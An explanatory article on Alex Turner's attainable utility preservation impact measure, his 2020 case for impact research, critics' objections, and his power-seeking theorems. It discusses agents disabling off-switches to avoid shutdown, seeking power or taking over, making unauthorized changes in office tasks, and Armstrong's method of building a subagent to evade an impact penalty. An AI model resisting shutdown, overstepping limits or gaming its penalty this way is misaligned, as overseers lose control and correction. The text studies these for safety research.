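# Alex Turner's 2020 case for impact measure research, and why he later gave it up

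## What is an impact measure, and how did Turner's version work?

An impact measure is a formula for how much an action matters. Designers subtract it from the reward an AI system earns, so that the system does its task without taking drastic actions. Several AI safety researchers proposed such formulas in the late 2010s. Alex Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University who posts online as TurnTrout, introduced one called attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2018. In a February 2020 essay, "Reasons for Excitement about Impact of Impact Measure Research", he defended the work mainly for the confusions it cleared up, since he doubted that impact measures would restrain advanced AI. By mid-2022 he was calling his own method "pointless for AGI alignment", the problem of getting AI systems of general, human-level ability or beyond to do what people want.

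### The problem of side effects

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. A training procedure then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects a lot of reward over time. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible. Designers always leave most of what they care about out of the reward function, and whatever they leave out does not affect how policies are scored.

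*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can fix the mistake at once, but the equipment stays broken. A change like this, which the task did not call for and the designers would not want, is a side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) points out that designers can't practically list every bad side effect and penalize each one, because every action has many effects. The paper's aim was to let designers specify only what the agent should do.

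Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, still start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, though they add that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a faulty objective have been benign. Side effects also occur in systems quite unlike a factory robot. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models each carried out 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because any change made before asking a question counted as a violation on those tasks; the rate on the other tasks averaged 8.4%. To score the runs, the benchmark's makers had to specify which changes the user permitted in each task. Impact measures were an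 attempt to do without such a list, and to act during training. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly addressed side effects in language-model agents at evaluation time.

### From physical change to attainable utility

The size of a physical change often doesn't match its importance, which is a problem for the obvious way to measure impact, by how much the world changes. Turner began with a measure of this kind, based on objects changing from one kind of thing into another. Hardly anyone minds if a vase turns red, but failing a critical exam can affect a person greatly while changing very little about the objects in the world. Rearranging unreachable stars would be an enormous physical change of no importance. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, repeats a more disturbing example from the earlier literature,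 in which an AI works out that its actions have very slightly tipped the Earth's balance and that this will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison.

Turner argued that impact happens to agents. An event affects someone to the extent that it changes their ability to get what they want. He called this ability attainable utility, meaning how much reward an agent could still collect from a given situation, for a given reward function. An unexpected $20,000 bonus raises it for most people, regardless of what they know about physics.

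This explains the word "impact" better but is not yet a safety method, because the designers would want to protect *human* attainable utility and cannot write the human goal down. (If they could, they would have used it as the reward function.) Turner instead measured the agent's own ability to achieve other goals, which could be arbitrary. This might work because the same events tend to affect the ability to achieve many different goals. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making any of its products. An agent that keeps its options open for many arbitrary goals will probably keep them open for the right one too, so there is still something left to optimize when the designers correct the reward function. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described the idea as an agent that could be more or less unaware of the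 true human goal "and still come out on top".

### The formula

With a single auxiliary goal, meaning a goal that serves only to measure impact, AUP replaces the task reward R with

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ / Q_aux(s,∅)) · |Q_aux(s,a) − Q_aux(s,∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing. Q_aux(s,a) is the attainable utility of the auxiliary goal, meaning the total reward, with later reward discounted, that the agent could expect if it took action a and then pursued the auxiliary goal as well as possible. The part between the vertical bars is therefore the change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by Q_aux(s,∅) turns this change into a proportion, so the units of the auxiliary reward don't matter. The designers choose λ, which sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

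In a simplified example with invented numbers, each route to a goal counts as one action. An agent can take a shortcut that permanently wedges a box into a corner, or a detour that leaves the box free. λ is 0.5, and the agent's auxiliary value if it waits is 10.

| Option | Auxiliary value | Penalty | Task value | Task value minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
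| Detour | 9 | 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The penalty makes the agent take the detour instead of the shortcut, even though nothing in the calculation refers to boxes. In this case, a wide range of λ values works. The agent goes back to the shortcut only when λ is below 0.1, and stands still only when λ is above 9.

Two features of the formula turned out to decide the results of the experiments. One is the baseline, the situation the agent's action is compared with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every natural change in the world, even the movement of a clock's hands, and has a reason to stop such changes. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had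 never acted, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It may therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which at each step compares acting with not acting from the current state.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives a counterexample to that, too, in which an agent driving a car may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Turner attributed this to a bad choice of what "doing nothing" means for a driver.

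The other feature is the absolute value, which makes the penalty count gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Gains matter because an agent that avoids shutdown is more able to do almost anything than it would be if it were off. If only losses counted, the agent would not be penalized for hiding in the factory.

### Five small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five tiny grid levels, where an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. In Options, the quick route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner. In Damage, the quick route runs into a pacing human. In Correction, the agent is shut off after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Offset is the level with the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent should let it pass. The agent earned 1 for saving the vase in Offset and 1 for reaching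 the goal in the other four levels. The side effect carried a penalty of 2, which counted towards the experimenters' score but not the agent's reward. The auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to states, 30 sets of them by default, with no information about crates or humans.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
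| One-step AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability is a rival measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

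One-step AUP fails on Correction because it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. The best way to pursue nearly any auxiliary goal after that step is to disable the switch, so both options include the same act, one step apart. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor used in the experiments, 0.996, disabling now has a value of 250 and waiting a step has a value of 249, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being off. Full AUP fixes this by comparing "disable, then wait several steps" with "wait the whole time", because the agent is switched off in the second case.

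The clean top row is limited evidence because the levels are very small (Correction has about 19 states) and Turner and colleagues designed Correction themselves. They also expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it adopted AUP's stepwise baseline and absolute value, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for using attainable utility. The more surprising result was that five random goals were enough. If abilities at different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "leave the crate alone".

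### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley, both at the Partnership on AI, had built SafeLife because small hand-made levels encourage solutions that work only on those levels. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for making patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. There are also green patterns nearby, often fragile, that have no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

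There were billions of states here, too many to assign each one a random number. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an encoder, a network that compresses what the agent sees, to reduce each view to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, then 3.9 million learning the real task under the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The schedule varied somewhat on the harder tasks. They compared this agent with one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

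| Task | AUP's reward against PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with cells that spawn at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting board, protected green cells better than AUP on the second and third tasks. On those tasks, the board doesn't change on its own, and the score comes close to rewarding the agent for changing nothing. The agent earned less reward under this penalty, and on the fourth task it usually earned none.

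The experimenters were surprised that a single auxiliary goal was enough, and they had no settled explanation. They suspected that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder for the agent to achieve, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. This fits the gridworld result, but it does not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one in SafeLife, when more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The word "random" also needs qualifying, because the encoder supplied useful structure even though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. When the team replaced it with a plain random projection of the screen, side effects fell by 48% on the fourth task but only slightly on the others.

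The work had other limits. The agents faced the same levels they had trained on, and they stopped moving when λ was too high. The penalty could also miss effects far from the agent, because these might never affect the agent's own abilities. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a January 2021 survey by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, called the early results promising for some types of side effect and the remaining challenges important, which seems about right for the evidence at that date.

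### The version for very capable agents

Turner wanted the idea to do more than stop robots from making messes. He distinguished the formulas from the instruction behind them, which he called conceptual AUP. The instruction is to pursue the goal without gaining power, where power roughly means the ability to achieve many different goals. He later defined power formally. A paperclip-making agent that followed the instruction would improve its production process in some narrow way, rather than copy itself or build factories everywhere.

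Turner based the idea that avoiding power is enough to avoid disaster on a claim he named the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that if an agent's goal is not aligned with what people want, the best policy for pursuing that goal will usually cause a catastrophe, because the goal gives the agent a reason to seek power. By a catastrophe, he meant something that destroys the ability of many agents to get what they want. He thought an AI with the wrong goal would take control from people because control helps it achieve that goal, not because it is hostile to them. If gaining control no longer benefited the AI, it would also lose its reason to cause the catastrophe. He allowed for exceptions, such as a goal that values harming people for its own sake, and he set aside the wider effects of many parties deploying such systems. Turner was not certain of the conjecture, and others disputed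 both it and conceptual AUP.

A formula for very capable agents would then have to measure power in a way that the agent could not game. One possible auxiliary goal is survival, with 1 point for each step the agent stays on. This is a decent proxy for power, since hoarding resources and avoiding shutdown both raise the expected score. But the agent is searching for plans that do well on its task without changing that score, and a clever enough search will find odd ones. Turner's example is a machine that watches the agent and, if the agent ever starts to pursue survival, limits it to the survival score it could originally have expected. The agent can then become as powerful as it likes without changing the measured score.

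In early 2020, Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goal with the agent's own. An agent with reward function R seeks power to do better at R, so it should be penalized for becoming better able to achieve R. R_AUP is R minus a penalty that is never negative, so the most R_AUP the agent can attain never exceeds the most R it can attain. Limiting how much R the agent can attain therefore also limits how much R_AUP it can attain.

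After some repairs the penalty became

λ · max(E[V_R after a] − E[V_R after ∅], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

where V_R is the most reward attainable from a state, Q_R(s,∅) is the same quantity if the agent first idles for a step, and E is an expected value. Reward earned in the current step no longer counts, because otherwise the agent would pay for doing its job. Losses no longer count either, since a mild plan has to be allowed to fall short of the best one. The divisor is what the agent gives up by idling for one step. Turner worried that a very capable agent's prospects would be close to the maximum whatever it did, so that changes in them would look tiny, and dividing by another small number keeps the penalty from fading away. He checked the formula on the Correction level, where the agent now resisted shutdown only if λ was 0.125 or less; one-step AUP had resisted up to 1. Whether it would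 produce mild behavior in a rich environment he left open.

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures of his own, found a way around it. His objection is easiest to see with the earlier formula. In one example, a robot has the goal of pressing a button in a long corridor lined with alcoves, any of which would give it the power to teleport. The penalty makes the robot keep its distance from the alcoves, so it zigzags towards the button. Then it finds parts for a second robot. Building one does not bring the first robot any nearer to an alcove, so it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever, and under a stepwise baseline doing nothing always has zero penalty. The second robot walks into the nearest alcove, teleports to the button and presses it.

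Using the agent's own reward, R, does not remove this loophole. Suppose the subagent will be ready in N turns if the agent keeps working and in N + 1 if it pauses. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn before maximizing R if it is finished on time, and to maximize R immediately if it is finished late. Either way one turn is lost, so working and pausing have the same expected value, and the formula measures no gain in power at any point during construction.

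Armstrong's general diagnosis was that an agent can lower its measured ability by restricting its own future actions, while still getting what it wants. Naiff and Goel summarize his results as showing that subagents can defeat a penalty on gaining ability, but not one on losing it. In Armstrong's analysis, however, the penalty on losing ability worked only with the never-acted baseline, and both penalties failed with the stepwise baseline. Turner's new formula penalized only gains and used the stepwise baseline, and either choice alone left it vulnerable to subagents.

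Turner basically agreed with the diagnosis, and wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive. He did not think the objection was fatal. He wrote that critics had said before that one flaw or another doomed AUP, and each time the flaw had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He conceded that none of his other fixes had removed this flaw, and took that as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix.

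## What was Turner's case for the research in February 2020?

By February 2020 Turner knew the objections to impact measures well, because he had asked for them. In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's future, gave him $30,000 towards his thesis. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, explained his reasons in the fund's *April 2019* (2019). He admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics, asked for criticism early and quickly produced something new. But he thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and that it might draw attention away from better approaches. He probably would not have recommended so large a grant if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

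### The pessimists' reasons

Turner quoted Habryka on the online forum LessWrong and asked people to explain their pessimism. He wrote that he wanted to understand their reasons and would not argue against them there.

Krakovna's main worry was that an impact measure would mostly respond to things nobody cares about. People ignore the exact positions of air molecules, but nothing would exclude them from a measure built without reference to human values. A random auxiliary goal in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air. Designers could limit the agent's senses so that it couldn't perceive air molecules, but then it might also fail to notice poisonous gas in a room. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Turner on AXRP, had a similar worry. He thought that choosing the right description of the world might require about as much human input as teaching an AI human values,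 and that designers who had managed that would no longer need an impact measure.

Krakovna made a weaker claim, that a measure could draw on human values and still be worth having if it was easier to design than a full account of those values. One existing technique inferred something like an impact measure just from the environment's starting state. In 2021 she still accepted that a measure could draw on human values. She told AXRP that one independent of them probably could not be useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on alignment.

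In Shah's version, three requirements conflict. An impact measure should be objective (independent of human values), be safe (prevent every catastrophe), and leave the AI able to do something useful. He thought researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and had little to offer on usefulness. He had illustrated this in a comment on Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). The agent in that post could never earn more than 1, so a flat penalty of 1.01 for any action would stop it from ever acting. Yet such a penalty would satisfy every requirement on Turner's list except capturing a natural concept.

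Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that AUP seemed to aim only at avoiding catastrophic side effects. If that is all it achieves, nobody should use the AI to invent a better widget, because a better widget isn't worth a lot of serious but non-catastrophic damage. People would have to reserve such an AI for tasks that reduce the risk of human extinction, and somehow stop everyone from using it for anything else.

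### A formula might exist and still not help

The February 2020 essay is the second-to-last of 15 posts in Turner's *Reframing Impact* (2019), an illustrated series that took him about 700 hours over nine months. He began by admitting there was a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula would match conceptual AUP, the instruction to pursue a goal without gaining power, because specifying a reward function exactly is very hard.

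Turner had some reasons for hope. The instruction is simple and natural. He had fixed earlier flaws by changing the design, so perhaps he could fix later ones too. Because very different goals favor the same intermediate steps, there are many ways to measure power, and one of them might be good enough. He also had an intuition that this kind of approach could work.

The argument from earlier fixes is weaker than it looks, because successful patches would be expected if the formula were nearly right but could also occur if it had missed the underlying concept. A commenter on the 2018 post had already described a pattern in which a critic finds a strange case, Turner shows that another part of the design handles it, and the critic sees no reason to expect that part to handle the next case. Krakovna thought in 2020 that the latest equations contained "a few epicycles" and suspected there were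 more problems nobody had addressed. Armstrong's subagents are some evidence for her view.

Even if someone found the formula, Turner was "not that excited" about using it to restrain advanced AI. Safety measures take time and computing power, and competition tempts people to skip them. He imagined designers starting with a heavy penalty and gradually lowering it until the agent did something reasonable, which would make training slow. A developer racing against competitors could easily lower it too fast.

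Turner thought impact measures would probably matter most if people could build powerful AI but did not know how to align it. A low-impact AI would then have to help humanity reach a stable and good future while every other developer kept the impact penalty in place. If even one developer set the penalty too low or left it out, that would end humanity's chance of reaching that future.

Turner's remaining concern came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected failure to be gradual. In Christiano's scenario, AI makes the world change ever faster, people depend on AI to cope, and over months or years they lose the ability to steer events. No single system needs to do anything drastic. Christiano asked in what sense these bad outcomes involve more impact than the good ones. People would want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve their institutions, which are also large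 effects, so limiting each agent's impact might block this help without preventing the loss of control.

These are mostly problems with how people would use an impact measure, so better mathematics would not solve them. By Turner's own account, his case for the research would have been weak if it had depended on deploying such a measure.

### Deconfusion

Turner's reason for continuing was deconfusion, a term he took from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained it as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused him when he was ten. He wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The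 best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. By twenty he was no longer confused. He was no better a mathematician than they had been, but later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

Soares gave a second example from physics. Michael Faraday discovered a great deal about electromagnetism by following an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read the notes and condensed them into three lines of mathematics, which other people could then build on.

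Soares thought AI needed this kind of work because people could build a very capable AI without understanding it, much as evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. Evolution selected for spreading genes, and humans ended up wanting ice cream and birth control. To do better, developers would need to know what they meant by "optimization" and by "aiming" it at something, and Soares said he himself still had to be careful to avoid talking nonsense when explaining either word. He also conceded that, for now, MIRI had to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations. The same difficulty applies to Turner's case, because a mistaken idea can feel as clarifying as a correct one, while a gridworld experiment can fail in a way that everyone sees.

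Matthew Barnett, another writer on LessWrong, had listed deconfusion as one of four ways impact measures could help. They could make an AI cautious while it is still learning what people want, so that it might start by doing laundry and become a chief executive only once it has a lot of evidence about human values. They could be a precaution during training, in case it produces a system with the wrong goals. They could limit an AI built for a narrow purpose, such as answering questions, so that it gives true answers without otherwise steering the world. Or, as deconfusion, research on them could clarify ideas even if nobody ever used the measures.

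Turner was most excited about the last of these, and the objections from Krakovna, Shah and Wei Dai hardly apply to it. Someone in the 2019 discussion who doubted that impact measures split alignment into easier problems had even made a similar point. In this person's view, studying relative reachability had shown how much any measure of change depends on how we choose to describe the world, which involves human values.

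### Arguments about power

Turner's main example of deconfusion was the dispute over whether AI systems would tend to seek power. He thought people could now ask precisely whether most reward functions have optimal policies that take over the planet. Formally, the question is whether those policies visit states with high POWER, his measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

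Turner replied to two familiar arguments that don't settle this question. The first is that chimpanzees don't try to take over the world. Turner replied that chimpanzees don't behave optimally, so they are no evidence about optimal policies. The second is that the reward functions that favor a takeover have "measure 0", meaning that the chance of drawing one at random is zero. Turner replied that for any state an agent can reach, the reward functions that make visiting it optimal have positive measure. If a state offers a high enough reward, the agent should go there, and small changes to the rewards don't alter that. This refutes the claim that the chance is zero but doesn't show how large it is.

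He also criticized an argument for his own side, which holds that a very intelligent AI will of course gather resources and avoid correction, because intelligent animals thrive while unintelligent ones fail to gain resources and die. He objected that animals aren't optimal and that evolution has narrowed the range of goals they might have, so they are a poor guide to goals in general.

The new question is clearer than the old dispute, but narrower. Someone who brings up chimpanzees may mean that no real system, including AI, is optimal, and results about optimal policies don't answer that objection. In a note to the closing post of the series, Turner acknowledged that his theorems covered only optimal policies in fully observable environments, which is unrealistic for real-world agents, but he still found them informative.

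Turner gave other examples of what the work had taught him, besides the new idea of impact itself. He had learned from trying to repair AUP how incentives to seek power can return to a formula intended to exclude them, though he found this harder to put into words. Two years earlier, he would have thought it "nuts" that an agent could avoid side effects by preserving its ability to pursue a single random goal. He argued that if this SafeLife result surprised researchers so much, something must be wrong with their understanding of reinforcement learning environments.

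### Turner's credences

With the closing post Turner published a list of probabilities, which makes his position unusually easy to check.

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists, as far as specifying the objective goes | 25% |
| For superhuman AI, penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal works better than penalizing gains for other goals | 65% |
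| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents below human level | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| Conceptual AUP prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| Attainable utility describes how people feel impacted | 95% |

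Multiplying 70% by 85% gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and conceptual AUP prevents catastrophe. Turner put the chance of a simple solution much lower, at 25%, even though that estimate covers any simple formula and not only versions of AUP. So he thought he had probably found the right idea but that nobody was likely to turn it into a simple equation, which fits the essay's emphasis on deconfusion.

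The 75% figure is harder to justify from the work itself, because it is about trained agents and the theorems were about optimal ones. Turner supported it with what he called strong intuitive arguments, the sort that his theorems were supposed to improve on.

### Can an agent pursue a goal without becoming more able to?

Shah doubted that conceptual AUP had a clear meaning. Optimizing for something means acting over time to get as much of it as possible, and most of those actions work by putting you in a better position to get more. An agent that isn't allowed to improve its position can only take whatever reward is immediately available, and Shah thought such an agent would be useless.

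Turner answered with a factory. An owner can ask a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month and threaten to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner then compared three plans:

- make 10 paperclips a day;
- make 10 a day, but also take over the planet and control a company that could make millions a day and never does;
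- take over the planet and make millions a day.

The first two produce the same number of paperclips, yet anyone can see that they differ in power.

Shah replied that he understood the factory example only because Turner had named the forbidden actions, and he was still unsure what they covered. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the workers stay longer, or switch to a source of steel that lowers the defect rate. He also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner said these were good questions and that he still felt there was something in the idea, but he put off a full answer.

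The closing post argues that if every catastrophe requires, say, ten times as much power as a reasonable plan does, designers can start with a strict penalty and relax it until the agent does something reasonable, long before it does anything catastrophic. A measure of power could then be imprecise about things like steel and overtime, but it would still have to register a takeover reliably when a very capable agent is looking for ways around it. The designers would also still need the patience that Turner doubted they would have.

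Shah raised a more technical problem in a comment on the February essay. If impact is a change in what an agent expects to be able to get, then an agent that acts optimally in a world it predicts perfectly never gains power, even while it takes over the planet, because its expectations never change. Turner replied that he meant power as people perceive it, in terms of opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. In that case, Shah said, "don't gain power" is like "be nice" or "do what I mean", which would also be fine instructions if a machine reliably followed them. Turner thought power was different because it doesn't refer to human values and because he could already formalize much of it. Shah agreed that there was more hope of formalizing power than niceness, but his original objection would still have to be answered for any formal version.

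After they continued the discussion in private, Turner clarified that he had been arguing only that conceptual AUP was correct, and that this should at most mildly raise confidence that real implementations would work for superintelligent AI. In another exchange with Shah, he accepted that an optimal agent in a sense "always had" the power it appears to gain, and said this made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for not gaining power. By then he was claiming much less than the list of credences might suggest to a casual reader.

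### Catastrophe without power-seeking

Krakovna was "puzzled and disappointed" that the series ended by recommending the agent's own goal as the thing to measure. She argued that random goals might at least cover what people care about, whereas the agent's own goal usually doesn't. She expected the new version to do badly in SafeLife. Turner agreed, but explained that it was for a different problem, in which a very capable agent competes with people for control. SafeLife has nobody to take control from. Krakovna replied that if she cared about the green patterns and the agent destroyed them all, it would be "cold comfort" that it had not sought power.

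Krakovna's best example was a general AI tasked with designing new viruses in a laboratory. It accidentally lets one escape, and the resulting pandemic kills most or all life on Earth. The pandemic doesn't improve the AI's ability to design viruses, so a penalty on gaining that ability would apply to reading a biology textbook but not to causing the pandemic. She noted that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can all happen without anyone taking over the world, so she saw no reason to assume that catastrophes caused by an AI would mostly come from seeking power.

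The example does not refute the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is about what unaligned goals *tend* to do. It does more damage to the argument Turner built on it, that avoiding power is enough to avoid catastrophe. He had allowed for exceptions, but a single exception in a safeguard could be enough to kill everyone. In a note to his 70% credence, Turner mentioned that Krakovna had intuitions against the conjecture.

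### Why this confusion first?

The replies from Shah and Krakovna do little to weaken the argument from deconfusion. They could even support it, since the two sides could now say fairly precisely where they disagreed. Turner wrote that finding the conjecture false would be an interesting discovery.

Barnett had noticed that almost any research clears up some confusion, so deconfusion alone does not show that impact deserves attention before other concepts. He thought it would be a kind of cheating to promise clarity from one line of research and then defend research in general when challenged. His own reasons for prioritizing impact were that impact measures focus attention on avoiding catastrophe and that the field had made visible progress.

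Turner was more emphatic. He called the deconfusion "a simple fact", partly because of results he had not yet published. He compared the subject to a stream full of gold nuggets. Discoveries were so easy to find, he argued, that researchers should gather all of them, because some might later connect with other important facts about alignment. He thought at least one already had, since instrumental convergence was clearly important to understand. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the research while the discoveries last, but a weaker one for giving it priority, because an easy discovery may never connect with anything.

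Some readers did report becoming less confused. Habryka, whose doubts had prompted the 2019 discussion, promoted *Reframing Impact* to LessWrong's curated list when the series was complete, and wrote that it had helped him think about alignment from a new perspective. A reviewer of *Towards a New Impact Measure* wrote that AUP had made more progress than they had thought possible and had clarified how instrumental convergence works. These are good signs, though a misleading framework can also make readers feel less confused.

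In a comment later in 2020, Turner agreed with Shah and another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, that there was no good explanation of how impact measures would work on very advanced AI. He was continuing because the work kept producing surprising results and was at the edge of what he could publish. He expected to finish his doctorate in about two years, and thought he might change direction then or sooner.

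## What did the power-seeking theorems prove, and how did they grow out of this work?

Turner began studying power while he was still working on impact measures. By his own dating, he worked on impact from spring 2018 to June 2022 and on power from fall 2019 to June 2022, so he was already doing both when he published the February 2020 essay. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), treats them as one project. He had set out to understand how agents cause side effects, and investigated power-seeking "along the way".

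The power-seeking theorems grew out of a puzzle about AUP. Penalizing an agent for changing its ability to pursue random goals made it avoid damage that people cared about, and in 2019 Turner could not formally explain why. He told AXRP that he wrote the first power paper to find out. He worked through what AUP would do in very small environments and realized that an explanation would also bear on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals favor the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on.

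Power-seeking was also central to Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture. Optimizing a proxy is known to lead to poor results on the true goal. Turner thought this explained why an AI with a slightly wrong goal would do somewhat badly, but not why everyone would die.

### A measure of power

The theory uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a set of states and actions that move the agent between them. The agent can see exactly which state it is in. Turner defined the power an agent has in state s as

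POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the attainable utility of a reward function R from state s, and E is the average over many reward functions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. A reward of 1 on every later step would add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by the fraction at the front converts the total to a per-step figure.

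Suppose an agent faces two doors that lock behind it. The first leads to a room it can never leave, and the second leads to a hallway where it can choose between two such rooms. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Behind the first door, the agent collects one room's reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. In the hallway, it can pick the better of two rooms, so its POWER is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the same two values for a similar example.

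If the agent is far-sighted enough to care only about where it ends up, it wants the best of the three rooms. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so the second door is optimal for two thirds of the draws. A different continuous distribution of rewards would change the POWER values but not this fraction.

The example also gives a rough idea of why AUP worked. If an accident seals off one of the hallway's two rooms, POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The value attainable for a random goal falls only if the sealed room was the better one for that goal, which is true half the time. The chance that none of five random goals is affected is 1 in 32. This helps to explain why five random goals were enough in the gridworlds, though not why one was enough in SafeLife.

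### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If only the first room ever had a reward, the first room would have the most POWER. To get a result that doesn't depend on this choice, Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements of the rewards. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The 10 is behind the first door in two of these and behind the second door in four.

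When the paper states that "most" reward functions favor an option, it means that for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favor that option as favor the alternative, not counting ties. An even split is enough, though a further condition rules out an even split in every case. The definition also gives every rearrangement equal weight, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

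The theorems, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, apply only to environments with symmetries. One of them covers agents with any degree of patience but requires an exact match. One action must lead to a part of the environment that contains a state-for-state copy of everything the other action offers, and the agent must be able to reach these states only through this choice. Turner called this "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". When it is met, the action that leaves more options tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER. In Turner's example, you phone a friend before going shopping, and you can either ask for a ride or say "I hate you, get out of my life". After the insult, you can do everything you could have done otherwise except get the ride.

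The requirement is easier to meet for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, because only the states or loops they end up in affect that average. If one set of destinations contains a copy of another and the two don't overlap, these agents tend to end up in the larger set. The best-known result applies this to shutdown, which designers often model as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

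The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who avoids the ghost keeps thousands of possible endings open. Filan found it odd that the argument depends on what the game-over screen shows. If it shows the final board, each board is a separate end state and the argument works. If every game ends on the same screen, a far-sighted agent need not tend to stay alive. Turner agreed that this made the argument a poor model of how a smart agent would behave. He suspected that a slightly weaker result would hold when the symmetry was only approximate, but he had not proved one.

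### Where power and optimality come apart

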